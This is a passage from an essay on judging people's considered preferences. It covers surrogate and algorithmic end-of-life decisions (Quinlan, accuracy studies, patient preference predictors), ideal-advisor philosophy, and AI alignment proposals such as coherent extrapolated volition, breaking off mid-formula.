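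The usual reason to trust Ruth's later judgment is that she knows more by then. Nielsen and Rehbeck make this argument when they say that revised choices better reflect what people want, because participants by then have strictly more information about the rules and their own choices. The argument is convincing when a single screen displays everything relevant, but less so over a month, because Ruth also forgets things. By the time she talks to her sister, she may no longer remember how tired the staff looked at B. Her last judgment deserves the most trust only if she still remembers what she learned earlier.

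Another suggestion is to wait until a person's answer stops changing, but people also stop changing their answers because they are tired or bored. The first time participants in the Ohio experiment could resolve a conflict with a given rule, they left it alone 31% of the time. The last time, they did so 40% of the time, a difference that could be chance. In a version where declining a rule cost a dollar, so that people accepted more rules and had more conflicts to resolve, the figure rose from 33% to 65%. Someone looking only at the final answers would have mistaken some of this fatigue for settled conviction. Benjamin and colleagues found that inconsistencies kept falling over two visits, but they don't know whether more rounds would have reduced them further.

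It is sometimes better to ask people later what they prefer, because an influence has worn off. In the poster experiment, a researcher who stopped at the end of the session would have missed the dissatisfaction that appeared weeks later. But new influences can also arise during the wait. If Ruth takes job B and comes to like it, her approval a year later may show either that B suited her all along or that she has adapted to it.

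Ruth could decide for herself when she has thought enough, which respects her more than letting a researcher decide. She has to answer the employers by some date anyway, and leaving a decision open has drawbacks. But a chatbot that is good at making people feel they have finished thinking would do well by this standard whatever it told them, so a developer shouldn't use this standard to test the chatbot.

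It seems better to vary the order in which people deliberate than to look for the one moment when their answer counts. A researcher could randomly assign people like Ruth to visit the offices first or to talk to their families first, give them all the same information by the end, and ask them again after a few days' rest. If the two groups chose B equally often, the order would at least not be pushing people in one direction. If they chose B at very different rates, the order would be determining some people's answers, and calling those answers considered would give them more authority than they deserve. Some philosophers have proposed imagining deliberation with no time limit, but that doesn't help a researcher decide when to ask.

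## Deciding for patients who cannot speak

A researcher who doubts Ruth's first answer can ask her again a week later, but doctors can't ask a patient in a coma, so a surrogate, usually a close relative, has to decide for her. Most American states tell surrogates to decide as the patient would have, a standard called substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) divides this standard into a question about what the patient would have decided in her present circumstances if she were able to, and a moral claim that we ought to follow that decision. Under the best-interests standard, the surrogate instead chooses the treatment that would be best for the patient. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) describes this as the standard for patients whose preferences are unknown.

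Suppose Ruth's mother, Joan, has a severe stroke. A feeding tube would give her perhaps two more years, without pain but unable to speak. Her doctors think those years would be worth having, but Joan always said she would hate to live like that. Under substituted judgment, Ruth should refuse the tube. Under the best-interests standard, the right choice depends on what makes a life good for Joan. If her informed desires determine that, as Sobel thinks, the two standards are similar. If two comfortable years are good for anybody, Ruth should accept the tube.

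### Karen Quinlan's lucid interval

In April 1975 Karen Ann Quinlan, a young woman from New Jersey, stopped breathing for at least two fifteen-minute periods. She never regained awareness, and a respirator kept her alive. Her father asked a court to make him her guardian, with the power to have the respirator removed. Her doctors declined to remove it, and the specialists who testified seemed to agree that removal would go against medical practice. A lower court sided with the doctors, but in March 1976 the New Jersey Supreme Court unanimously ruled that professional standards shouldn't prevent her father from having the respirator removed.

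Writing for the court in *In re Quinlan* (1976), Chief Justice Richard Hughes imagined Karen Quinlan "miraculously lucid for an interval", aware of her condition and about to return to it. He had no doubt that she could then choose to stop the respirator, even if she would die. This idealization changes much less about the person than the ones economists apply to soda drinkers, because it only restores Karen's lucidity and tells her the prognosis.

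The court still had to find out what the lucid Karen would choose. She had told friends that she wouldn't want doctors to prolong her life by such means, but she was talking about other people's illnesses, and the court thought her remarks too remote and impersonal to carry much weight. So it allowed her guardian and family to give their "best judgment" of what she would choose. Hughes added that society should accept their decision because he thought the overwhelming majority of people would choose the same for themselves or for those closest to them. He was therefore relying on her relatives' judgment and on a guess about the population, and researchers have since tested how accurate both are.

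The experts had expected Karen to die soon after doctors took her off the respirator, but she went on breathing without it until 1985. A lucid Karen would presumably have heard the same forecast, so even she wouldn't have been fully informed.

### Scoring relatives against patients

Psychologists who scored students' taste in jam had no independent record of which jam each student ought to like. Surrogates are easier to test because their job is to predict a person's answer, and many people who may one day need a surrogate can still give that answer themselves. Researchers ask a person to imagine being unable to make her own decisions, such as during a long coma after a stroke, and to say whether she would want doctors to revive her if her heart stopped. They separately ask her surrogate to predict her answer.

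Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarise their 2006 review, which combined 16 studies of this kind. The studies put 151 scenarios to 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and produced 19,526 pairs of answers. Surrogates predicted patients' answers correctly about 68% of the time.

The 68% agreement between surrogates and patients is better than a coin toss but still unimpressive. If patients and surrogates each said yes to treatment six times in ten, they would agree 52% of the time by chance, and kappa would be about 0.33. Some writers conclude that relatives are useless. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, for example, says that surrogates are no more reliable than chance, which goes too far if chance means tossing a coin.

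The obvious remedies don't seem to help. In the review, surrogates chosen by the patients did no better than relatives selected by a legal hierarchy, and pairs who had discussed treatment did no better than pairs who hadn't. *Advance Directives as Acts of Communication* (Ditto, Danks and colleagues, 2001) reports a randomised trial of written instructions with 401 outpatients aged 65 or over and the surrogates they had chosen. In four of the five groups, the patient completed an advance directive, which records a person's wishes in case she later can't express them. Some directives covered specific illnesses and treatments, and others set out the patient's general values. The surrogate read the directive before predicting what the patient would want, and in two of these groups the pair also discussed it. None of the four groups predicted more accurately than the control group, which had no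 directive. Among patients who had never completed a directive before, discussion did make the pairs feel that the surrogate understood the patient better.

Part of the problem may be that relatives are judging what is best for the patient instead of predicting what she would choose. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates paid more attention to the patient's well-being than to her preferences, and a review that found better predictions when researchers specifically told relatives to use substituted judgment. A daughter who agrees to a feeding tube may know that her mother would refuse it.

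Relatives also tend to overrate what they know. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) analysed a survey of 667 people aged 50 or over in Switzerland, nearly all questioned shortly before the pandemic. More than 80% thought they knew their partner's wishes about medical treatment rather well or very well. The survey covered three treatments, and the last column of the table shows how often a stranger would be wrong by always guessing the most common wish.

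| Treatment | Most common wish | Partners who were wrong | Stranger who would be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resuscitation (CPR) if the heart or breathing stopped, in current health | Have it (63.3%) | 27.3% | 36.7% |
| Life-prolonging measures when recovery of capacity is unlikely | Forgo them (94.6%) | 8.4% | 5.4% |
| Reduced awareness to relieve unbearable symptoms | Accept it (59.1%) | 30.4% | 40.9% |

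Partners seem to do better than the stranger on two of the three questions, but they could also say they had no idea, which he never does. Counting only correct answers, partners averaged 1.9 out of three, and the stranger would get about 2.2. This is a little unfair to the partners, since some who said they had no idea would have guessed right. It still suggests that living with someone for decades adds surprisingly little to knowing what most people want. The most confident partners got about half a question more right than the unsure ones, so their confidence had some basis.

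### Projection

If Ruth doesn't know whether Joan would want CPR, she may answer with what she would want herself. *Projection in Surrogate Decisions About Life-Sustaining Medical Treatments* (Fagerlin, Ditto and colleagues, 2001) reports two studies of this tendency. In one, 60 college students predicted a parent's wishes, and in the other, surrogates predicted the wishes of 361 elderly outpatients. The surrogates also said what they would want for themselves in the same scenarios. Their predictions were closer to their own wishes than to the other person's, and most of their errors came from projection. Economists have found a similar tendency in people who restrict others' choices for the others' benefit.

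Projection can be reasonable. In the Swiss survey, two people picked at random would agree about CPR 54% of the time, and about life-prolonging measures 90% of the time. A surrogate who knows nothing about the patient can therefore usually predict the patient's view of life-prolonging measures from her own, and relatives probably have more in common than strangers. Fagerlin and colleagues also found that surrogates who projected were right more often than those who predicted the opposite of their own wishes.

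This makes a high score hard to interpret. Ruth might be right because she listened to her mother, or because they happen to want the same thing. The difference matters most when Joan wants something unusual, because projection will then probably fail and patients with unusual wishes have the most to gain from substituted judgment. A study could tell the two explanations apart by scoring only the cases where the surrogate and the patient want different things.

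### Doctors as judges

A doctor knows much more than Ruth about life after a stroke. But several studies described by Shalowitz and colleagues found that physicians predicted patients' choices even less accurately than surrogates did. In *Stop the Silent Misdiagnosis*, Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn (2012) call this kind of error a misdiagnosis of preferences. They cite research in which doctors believed that 71% of breast cancer patients would rate keeping their breast as a top priority, while only 7% of patients did. These figures compare groups, so they don't show how well a doctor would judge the preferences of a patient she had talked to at length. But a doctor who starts out so wrong about what patients want may not think to ask them.

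Doctors also recommend treatments that they wouldn't choose for themselves. In *Physicians Recommend Different Treatments for Patients Than They Would Choose for Themselves*, Ubel, Angott and Zikmund-Fisher (2011) asked American physicians to choose between two operations for colon cancer, one with a higher death rate and the other with more lasting side effects. About 38% of the physicians who imagined having the cancer themselves chose the operation with the higher death rate, but only about 25% of those advising a patient recommended it. In a second scenario, about a treatment for bird flu, 63% chose the option with the higher death rate for themselves and 49% recommended it.

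The aspirin study used pharmacists' own purchases as its standard and didn't ask what they would recommend to customers. Ubel's experiment suggests that the two might have differed, but it doesn't show which is better for the patient. Doctors may recommend the safer operation because they think, perhaps rightly, that most patients care more about survival than doctors do. They may also find a death harder to defend than a side effect. Similarly, Hughes wrote in 1976 that the threat of lawsuits must have influenced medical standards, though he accepted that it hadn't affected Karen's own doctors. Neither explanation justifies treating a doctor's recommendation as the patient's own preference, and the same caution applies when clinicians grade a chatbot's advice.

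### Predicting from people like the patient

Shalowitz and colleagues proposed to make Hughes's guess about the population more precise. They used published surveys to derive a rule that uses no information about the individual patient except her prognosis. It predicts that she wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance that she will afterwards be able to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise does not. When they applied the rule to the scenarios it could cover in the earlier studies, it predicted patients' wishes correctly in 78.5% of cases, compared with 78.4% for surrogates in the same scenarios.

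The surrogates scored higher than 68% here, probably because these scenarios were easier, with familiar situations such as coma. Many of the scenarios also gave no exact odds, so the researchers had to classify descriptions like "unlikely" as good or bad prospects before they could apply the rule. Even so, a rule that used no information about the individual patients did as well as people who knew them intimately. In one national survey, 75% of 1,311 adults said they wouldn't want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery, but the rule will always be wrong about any patient who would.

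A more detailed predictor might identify some of these patients. The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed one in 2014, which they called a patient preference predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) explains, they suggested large surveys recording people's age, religion, education, health, values and experiences, and the treatments they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then estimate an unconscious patient's likely preference from the answers of people who resemble her. Bartels simulated informed votes in much the same way, but he could never check them against how the same people would vote once informed.

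Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, built what they describe as the first working patient preference predictor that uses machine learning. They used data on 1,811 people from the same Swiss survey to try to predict whether each person would want CPR. One model used only demographic data, another used facts a hospital would probably have on record, and a third used more information about the person's preferences. They repeatedly trained each model on four-fifths of the people and tested it on the rest. The best accuracy was 70.6%, and all three models predicted people's choices more accurately than their partners did.

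This is a real improvement on the partners but only a modest one on always predicting yes. In *Older adults' medical preferences for the end of life*, which used 1,430 respondents from the same survey, 58.6% wanted CPR, so a model that always predicted yes would be right about 59% of the time without any data on the individual. The comparison with partners may also overstate the models' advantage if it counted a partner's "no idea" as a mistake, since a model always gives a prediction. And the test covered only one decision, which people made with their current health in mind, so it doesn't show how well the models would predict what Joan would want after her stroke.

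A model's predictions also depend on whose choices it was trained on and why they made them. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates* points out that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order, partly because of cultural differences and historical mistrust. If a patient has no such order because she fears doctors will give up on her too early, a model trained on this data could wrongly predict that she wants every possible treatment.

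### A model of one patient

Brian Earp and his colleagues proposed a more personal predictor in 2024. They would further train a large language model on material by or about the patient, such as emails, medical records, interviews and, if she agreed, social media posts. Her family or doctors could then ask it what she would want. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues reply to their critics and say they have not yet finished and formally tested a detailed prototype.

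Earp and colleagues are encouraged by a study in which researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and built a simulation of each person. The simulations reproduced people's survey answers about 85% as consistently as the people themselves did two weeks later. Earp and colleagues comment that 85% accuracy would be much better than most human surrogates. But the 85% is relative to people's own consistency, so it can't be compared directly with the surrogates' 68%, which is the share of answers they got right. If people repeat 80% of their own answers after two weeks, a simulation that is 85% as consistent gets 68% of them right, the same as the surrogates. The survey questions weren't about medical treatment, so this doesn't show that a simulation would do no better than Ruth.

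A group at the National University of Singapore reports a higher figure, 86.7% agreement between participants and the system, for a prototype that asks people about a series of scenarios and infers how they weigh concerns such as comfort, independence and being a burden. Its page, NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, doesn't give the number of participants or compare the system with relatives. The related study it cites, *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), had 15 participants, and 13 out of 15 is 86.7%. Nine of the 15 changed a preference between scenarios. If participants saw the system's suggestion before they said whether they agreed, some may have agreed only because it seemed reasonable.

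Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, raises a difficulty that better accuracy wouldn't remove. If Joan's emails show what she would want, Ruth can read them herself and get more context than the model's summary gives. If they don't, the model will produce something plausible that at best reflects what people like Joan tend to want. The first problem arises in an example from Earp and colleagues, who imagine a model that explains its prediction by citing a 1990 email in which a man called John said he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate. Once somebody has found that email, the family hardly needs the prediction.

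A search tool might do this part of the job with less risk of making things up. Still, the dilemma seems too simple. Joan may have left hundreds of small clues, none of them decisive alone, and a good model might combine them better than Ruth could. But so far there is no good evidence that any model can do this for medical decisions.

### Correct predictions and the patient's authority

Many critics think that even a predictor that was always right would not be enough, because respect for a patient's former autonomy requires a decision based on her own values and reasons. A statistician who could infer Ellen's vote with certainty from her income and religion would have no right to fill in her ballot paper. Similarly, if doctors withhold treatment from Joan because 90% of people like her would refuse it, they may be doing what she would have wanted, but they are basing the decision on facts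 about other people.

The comparison with voting is weaker than it looks, because Joan can't decide for herself, whereas Ellen can still vote. Someone will have to guess for Joan, and a relative who projects their own preferences onto her is also relying on facts about another person. Earp and colleagues add that if a grandfather would refuse treatment below a certain chance of recovery, his family can respect that without understanding why. Their personalised predictor is also meant to meet the objection by using the patient's own words. It does so only to the extent that the prediction comes from those words, and a model trained on millions of other people's writing may fill the gaps with those people's views.

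The most convincing reply rests on the patient's consent, whatever kind of data the predictor uses. Shalowitz and colleagues suggest that people could state in advance whether they want a relative or a predictor to decide for them. If Joan had read about the error rates and chosen the predictor, doctors who followed it would be carrying out her decision. Others have proposed that the model draft an advance directive for her to correct and approve while she still can. A method she consented to may have a better claim to be followed than a more accurate one she never heard of. She might also reasonably care more that Ruth decides than that Ruth decides correctly. But many people never complete a directive, so the problem remains for them.

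Supporters of predictors also disagree with some critics about what counts as a correct prediction. The philosopher Ben Schwan asks whether a predictor should aim at the choice a patient would actually make or at the one that best fits her values. Earp and colleagues choose the second. They wouldn't withhold a drip from an unconscious man merely because a needle phobia had made him refuse one when he was awake. That is sensible in the needle case, but it brings back the problem of the Friday cola. Someone must decide which of a patient's refusals express her values and which are only fear, and a horror of life on machines could be either. Aiming at values also changes what the accuracy figures mean, because the tests score predictions against the answers people actually gave, including any that came from fear.

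### The answer a healthy person gives

The reference standard in all these studies is what a person says now about a situation she has only imagined. Shalowitz and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can find out what incapacitated patients want. Hughes's lucid Karen would have spoken during her illness, with some idea of what she was going back to. A healthy 70-year-old answering a question about comas knows much less about the condition she is judging.

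Some people's preferences also change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review which found that most end-of-life preferences stayed stable over time and across changes in health, but that roughly 30% of patients changed theirs unpredictably. Surrogates may find it especially hard to judge a life with impairments. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, a small study with about 22 surrogates, found that their decisions matched the other person's less closely when the outcome was physical or cognitive impairment than when it was death.

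Suppose Joan said at 70 that she would rather die than live with severe dementia. At 78 she has it, no longer remembers saying so, and seems to enjoy her meals and the radio. If she gets pneumonia, a perfect predictor trained on her earlier answers will predict that she would have refused treatment. Substituted judgment, as Earp and colleagues interpret it, gives priority to what she wanted when she was last able to decide for herself, though they think doctors should also ask about her present wishes as far as she can express them. Someone who gives more weight to her present wishes would treat the pneumonia. They would accept that the prediction is right about what Joan used to want, but think she has changed somewhat since then.

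Researchers could narrow this gap by following people who are likely to lose capacity soon. Earp and colleagues suggest comparing predictions with what these patients say shortly before losing capacity and, where possible, after they recover. That would be much better evidence than a healthy person's guess, but illness may have changed the patients who recover. Their incapacity was also temporary, whereas Karen Quinlan's family had to decide for someone whom the doctors did not expect to recover.

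## The fully informed self in philosophy and in plans for AI

The New Jersey court imagined Karen Quinlan as lucid and aware of her prognosis, but no better informed than that. Philosophers who define a person's good as what she would want if fully informed imagine her knowing much more, because they want a definition that covers every choice in her life. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (Muehlhauser and Williamson, 2013) traces this idea back at least to Henry Sidgwick, who in 1874 considered defining a man's future good as what he would desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of everything he could do. The economists who modeled households as having a dietitian's knowledge, and the political scientists who simulated informed votes, were measuring rough versions of this fully informed self. Philosophers have mostly asked whether such a self is possible and why anyone should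 listen to her.

### Brandt's therapy and Railton's advisor

In 1979 the American philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test for desires that he called "cognitive psychotherapy". A person repeatedly brings to mind the facts that bear on a desire, as vividly as she can and at times when they could affect it. Nobody praises, scolds or rewards her while she does this. Brandt counted only the desires that survive this process as rational.

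Suppose Ruth is drawn to job B partly because her father used to say that people who go home at five never get anywhere. She spends several evenings vividly recalling friends who go home at five and have done well. If B then appeals to her less, Brandt would say that this part of her wish was irrational. If B appeals to her just as much, he would accept the wish, whatever its origin. The test is attractive because only facts can change her mind, and nobody has to tell her what is worth wanting.

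But a fully informed person doesn't need the same things as the rest of us. Muehlhauser and Williamson give the example of someone who wants to see a film. It would be good for her to look up the times, but her fully informed self already knows them and so doesn't want to look them up. Defining what is good for her as whatever her fully informed self wants to do would wrongly imply that looking up the times isn't good for her.

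Peter Railton avoided this result in 1986 by adding a second step. He asked what the informed self would want her actual self to want, rather than what she would want for herself. The informed self knows that her actual self doesn't know the film times, so she would want her to look them up. The philosopher Connie Rosati later called theories of this kind "ideal advisor" theories. The second step also matters for choosing jobs. An informed Ruth might do very well in job B because she knows which colleagues to avoid and how to refuse overtime, yet advise the actual Ruth, who knows neither, to take A.

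### Could one mind compare every life?

To advise Ruth on how to live, the ideal advisor has to know what each life open to her would be like. David Sobel, who later defended informed desires against Enoch, argued in 1994 that nobody could know this in the way the theory requires. In Muehlhauser and Williamson's summary, his premises are that a person can judge some lives only by having lived them, and that living one life can leave her unable to live another without bias. For example, someone who has spent ten years in a hectic office may find a quiet one dull, even if she wouldn't have at twenty-two.

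Sobel thought the most plausible way round this was for the advisor to live each life in turn, forgetting it before starting the next, and then recover all the memories at the end. He doubted that it would work. Suddenly remembering a quiet life alongside a thousand others may be so unlike living it that she would misjudge it. The process might also drive her mad. We could insist on a sane advisor, but if everyone similar enough to Ruth would go mad, there would be no advisor to consult.

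Rosati argued in 1995 that knowing what a life is like takes a certain personality as well as information. A shy woman and a gregarious one can go to the same party and learn different things about parties. Nobody can be both at once, so either a person's fully informed self misses what some lives have to offer, or it has to become so many different people that it is unclear why its preferences should settle what is good for that person.

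The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky disputed the first of Sobel's premises in the comments on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*. If he became addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was wonderful, but he doesn't want an advisor to count that as a reason to give him any. So the person who has lived a life isn't always its best judge. Perhaps the advisor should predict how each life would feel and judge the predictions by Ruth's current values. This is convincing for heroin but less so for job B, because Ruth's dislike of long hours may rest on a poor idea of what they are like, and she consulted an advisor to improve on such ideas.

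A more modest reply is that Ruth doesn't need someone who can rank every possible life. She has two job offers, and a sensible friend who has done both kinds of work could tell her a lot. That is enough for the informed self to be a source of evidence, but the definition needs an advisor who can get every comparison right.

### The same facts in a different form or order

David Velleman raised a problem for Brandt in 1988: full information has to reach the advisor in some form, and the form can affect what the advisor prefers. Ruth can learn that she will get home at eight in the evening if she takes job B by reading a sentence, looking at a timetable or watching a film of a cold station platform in January. All three are accurate, but the film may put her off far more. Brandt's requirement that she picture the facts as vividly as possible doesn't solve this, because a film of the day she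 clears her debts could be just as vivid.

Don Loeb made a similar point about order in 1995. If Ruth first takes in what it is like to be free of debt, she may come to think the long hours are worth it. If she starts with the hours, the money may look like poor compensation, even though she ends up with the same facts. The trolley cases give some reason to take this seriously, since the philosophers' verdicts depended on which case came first, although their information was far from complete.

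A defender could answer that something is good for Ruth only if she would want it no matter which reasonable form and order the information came in. If some orders lead her to prefer job A and others job B, neither job is better for her. I see nothing incoherent in this, but the theory then gives less guidance, and perhaps the least on the difficult choices for which people want advice. Someone also has to decide which orders are reasonable.

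### An advisor who pities Ruth

Railton's second step assumes that the advisor wishes Ruth well and can judge her life fairly. Sobel wondered whether the advisor could judge it fairly after experiencing far better lives. She might see Ruth's life as we might see our own after a severe brain injury, and conclude that Ruth would be better off dead because of the contrast with her own life, rather than because of anything terrible in Ruth's.

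Yudkowsky traces this worry to a known quirk of human judgment. People judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to their current situation, and a loss typically hurts two to two and a half times as much as an equal gain pleases. Experimenters can exploit this to lead people into circular choices, so anyone building a consistent advisor would have to remove it anyway. The advisor would then compare outcomes for Ruth without treating Ruth's whole life as a loss. The advisor would also have an accurate model of Ruth and would know how much a modest pay rise would please her. Another commenter thought an advisor with such powers would simply recommend raising Ruth to the advisor's own level.

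An advisor who knows everything and doesn't pity Ruth would still be a stranger deciding what she should prefer. The advisor may care about things she cannot understand, and having an accurate model of her wouldn't make the advice any easier for her to accept.

### Why improve the desires at all?

Enoch's challenge, from 2005, applies even if the ideal advisor is possible and kind. Sobel's reply, that a person who has never tasted pineapple hasn't yet formed a view of it, justifies giving Ruth facts about the jobs. But many philosophers idealize more than a person's information. John Harsanyi's version, from 1982, requires the greatest possible care in reasoning and the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. Others add a vivid imagination, or calm. It is hard to see how Sobel's reply justifies these changes. Calm may be the right state of mind for choosing a pension, but some people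 would rather choose a husband when they are less calm, and more facts about the possible husbands wouldn't tell them which state of mind to trust.

The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that both sides of this debate have missed the different roles that idealization can play. He thinks subjectivism requires idealized attitudes, though not the kind most subjectivists have in mind. If he is right, subjectivists can answer Enoch, but that answer doesn't automatically support the all-knowing advisor.

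### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asked what goal to give an AI far more intelligent than people. He thought that any short list of moral principles would leave out things people care about, and that the programmers had no right to decide for everyone. So he proposed that the AI should work out what humanity would want it to do.

Yudkowsky begins with a man named Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred chooses box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B. Extrapolating means working out that volition from a model of Fred's mind and facts that the AI has but Fred lacks. Yudkowsky then adds further changes, one at a time.

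Fred would also think faster. If he plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but would find and prefer a simpler way after a week's thought, his volition is for the simpler way.

Suppose an AI is working out Fred's volition, which depends partly on what he would want if he were more the person he wishes he were. Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that he simply hates Steve. But Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes one day to hate nobody. With less hatred he would be horrified by his plan, so the AI does not count the killing as part of his volition.

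Yudkowsky wants the AI to predict what Fred would become if he had grown up further alongside other people, not if he made all his decisions alone in a padded cell, because people improve partly through each other's company. The AI should also count only those of Fred's desires that he would want it to count, which gives him a say in the procedure.

None of this guarantees a clear answer, even for Fred. Yudkowsky therefore introduces three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation, though he calls the measures makeshift. This section applies them to Ruth.

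| Measure | Meaning | Example | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | How unpredictable the extrapolated wish is | An informed Ruth is as likely to want A as B | Leaves the options open |
| Muddle | How far the wish contradicts itself | In job A she would want B, and in job B she would want A | Gives the wish less weight |
| Distance | How hard it would be to explain the wish to her present self | She would accept a point about train fares at once, but might need years of education to see another point | Becomes more reluctant to act on the wish |

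For humanity as a whole, the AI looks for coherence, meaning strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes with little strong opposition. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a mild, muddled one shared by 60%. Yudkowsky also wanted stopping the AI to be easier for people than starting it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't grasp. He thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. When the predictions are too chaotic, the AI should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess.

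This kind of caution seems wise when the AI rules out a few of countless possible futures, but it gives less guidance when there are only two. If Ruth has to take one of her offers, stopping her from taking A is the same as making her take B.

Yudkowsky changed his mind about some of this before he finished the essay. He thought strict rules about agreement might make it too hard for people to improve on the programmers' first attempt, so he treated them instead as rules that people might later choose to live under. The first procedure only has to determine what procedure people would want, and if they would want none, the AI should replace itself with something else or shut down. Arbital's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* limits the AI to whatever most people, once extrapolated, would predictably want in common. It recommends the idea only to developers who are extremely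 confident that they can align an AI with a complicated goal.

It is hard to say whether there would be much in common. A commenter on the forum post *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* argues that agreement gets harder the further we extrapolate, because people's ideas of who they wish to be differ more than their everyday wants. The commenter would first find what people agree on, then extrapolate. That could easily give a different result, so Loeb's problem of order arises for humanity as a whole too.

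Yudkowsky didn't want people to overrule their friends based on what those friends would want if they knew more. He thought we are bad at predicting this and too fond of interfering, so if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should accept his decision. A chatbot that helps Ruth choose a job seems much closer to a friend than to a superintelligence, so the same rule would suit it.

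### A parliament of possible selves

Finding out what humanity would want probably involves finding out what individuals would want, so Muehlhauser and Williamson asked whether Sobel's objections also apply to Yudkowsky's proposal. They noticed that ideal advisor theories usually define a person's good, so a single absurd answer counts against them. Yudkowsky needs only good evidence of what that good is, which a method can provide even if it is sometimes wrong.

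To see how such a method might address the objections, they borrowed an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI simulates many versions of Ruth, starting from different ages and developing along different paths. Some of these versions form a parliament, where they vote and make trades. A version who cares mostly about debt might accept job A if the others agree to cut back on holidays.

The parliament helps with another of Sobel's objections, that the informed Ruth of thirty and the informed Ruth of sixty may give conflicting advice and neither has an obvious right to overrule the other. It also doesn't require amnesia, because each member lives only one life, but this means no member can compare her life with all the others from experience. If most of the paths would drive Ruth mad, most members chosen at random would be mad. Simulations this detailed might also be people with their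 own interests. Muehlhauser and Williamson concede that the parliament may not prevent its members from pitying the real Ruth.

One commenter asked why a vote should settle conflicts within a person when few people think a vote settles how to compare different people's well-being. The question seems fair, because although a vote will produce an answer, someone has to choose how much weight each version of Ruth gets.

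### A definition by simulated deliberation

In 2012 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a more exact definition. Researchers would fit a mathematical model of one person's brain to recordings of her. In the definition, this simulated person has an unlimited computer in a simulated setting. She can think for as long as she likes, run copies of herself and study simulated worlds. When she is ready, she writes a rule that scores every possible future. The AI's goal is to bring about futures that score well by her rule, whatever it turns out to be.

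Running this simulation would be impossible, but nobody has to run it. Mathematicians often have good evidence about a number they can't calculate, and an AI could reason about the rule in the same way. It might not know how the simulated person would rank two kinds of city, but it could be nearly certain that she would give human extinction a low score.

Christiano's definition is much more precise than talk of what we would want if we knew more. It even has an answer to the stopping problem, because deliberation ends when the simulated person says it does. But this precision doesn't make the result authoritative. Two simulated Ruths who consulted different copies first could submit different rules, and under the definition each rule would be correct for the AI that used it. Spending a subjective thousand years with only simulations might also change her in ways the real Ruth would dislike.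 Yudkowsky meant his padded cell as a warning against something similar, although Christiano's simulated person could create company for herself.

### Who decides what counts as an improvement?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had been inclined to accept the theory, argued in 2021 that no choice of idealization has the authority that people hope for. One of his examples is a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. She would call the change brainwashing before reading the novel and insight afterwards. Her fully informed self has presumably read it. If there is no independent truth about what is worth wanting, we have no standard beyond her own attitudes for judging whether the novel made her better or worse.

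Carlsmith argues that a being who knew all the facts would hardly be human, so even giving people all the facts, which looks like the most neutral procedure, may not be neutral. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light and can't explain why to anyone smaller. The ordinary Carlsmith would prefer a field of happy puppies. It is unclear whether the enlarged version has seen something valuable or gone wrong.

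We could instead improve people in the ways they favour, as Yudkowsky does when he asks who they wish they were. But people are as divided about this as about anything else, and it isn't obvious why a wish about one's wishes should outrank the wishes themselves. The woman with the Friday cola has both kinds of wish. We also can't ask how an improved self would want us to improve her, because we would first need to know which self was the improved one. Her approval of the changes wouldn't settle that, since a brainwashed person will often approve of the brainwashing.

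Carlsmith considers the hope that all reasonable procedures lead to similar results, which may be true but hasn't been shown. He also points out that a person's possible selves can disagree about much and still agree on some things. If almost none of them would devote a life to eating bricks, that is a good reason not to. He concludes that we can treat these selves as advisors and choose how far to trust them, and that this choice partly creates our values instead of discovering them.

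I find this persuasive, and it would make the fully informed self much less useful to a researcher. Ruth could learn from knowing that most of her better-informed selves would take job A. But if she took job B, a researcher couldn't judge her choice wrong for that reason alone, because how much to defer to those selves was up to her.

### Endorsement on reflection as a score

AI developers now use a simpler version of the idea. Anthropic has a constitution for its AI model Claude, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave. Under the 2026 version, whether it is acceptable for someone to rely on Claude depends partly on whether she would endorse doing so on reflection. A person who needs a working program may be glad never to learn programming, while a student who hopes to become a programmer may later wish that Claude had made her try. Claude can't wait for them to reflect, so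 it has to predict what they would think, much as a surrogate does for a patient.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, turn endorsement into a formal condition. They argue that AI systems inevitably change what people want, so developers should govern those changes instead of treating preferences as fixed. They write τ for a whole course of events, including what the AI does, how it presents things, and what the person believes and prefers at each step. Her preferences at step t are θ_t, and the last step is T. The AI tries to increase her well-being, which it can only estimate, but it may do so only in ways that satisfy five conditions. For reflective endorsement, the score is:

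J_refl(τ) = D_refl(τ; θ_T)

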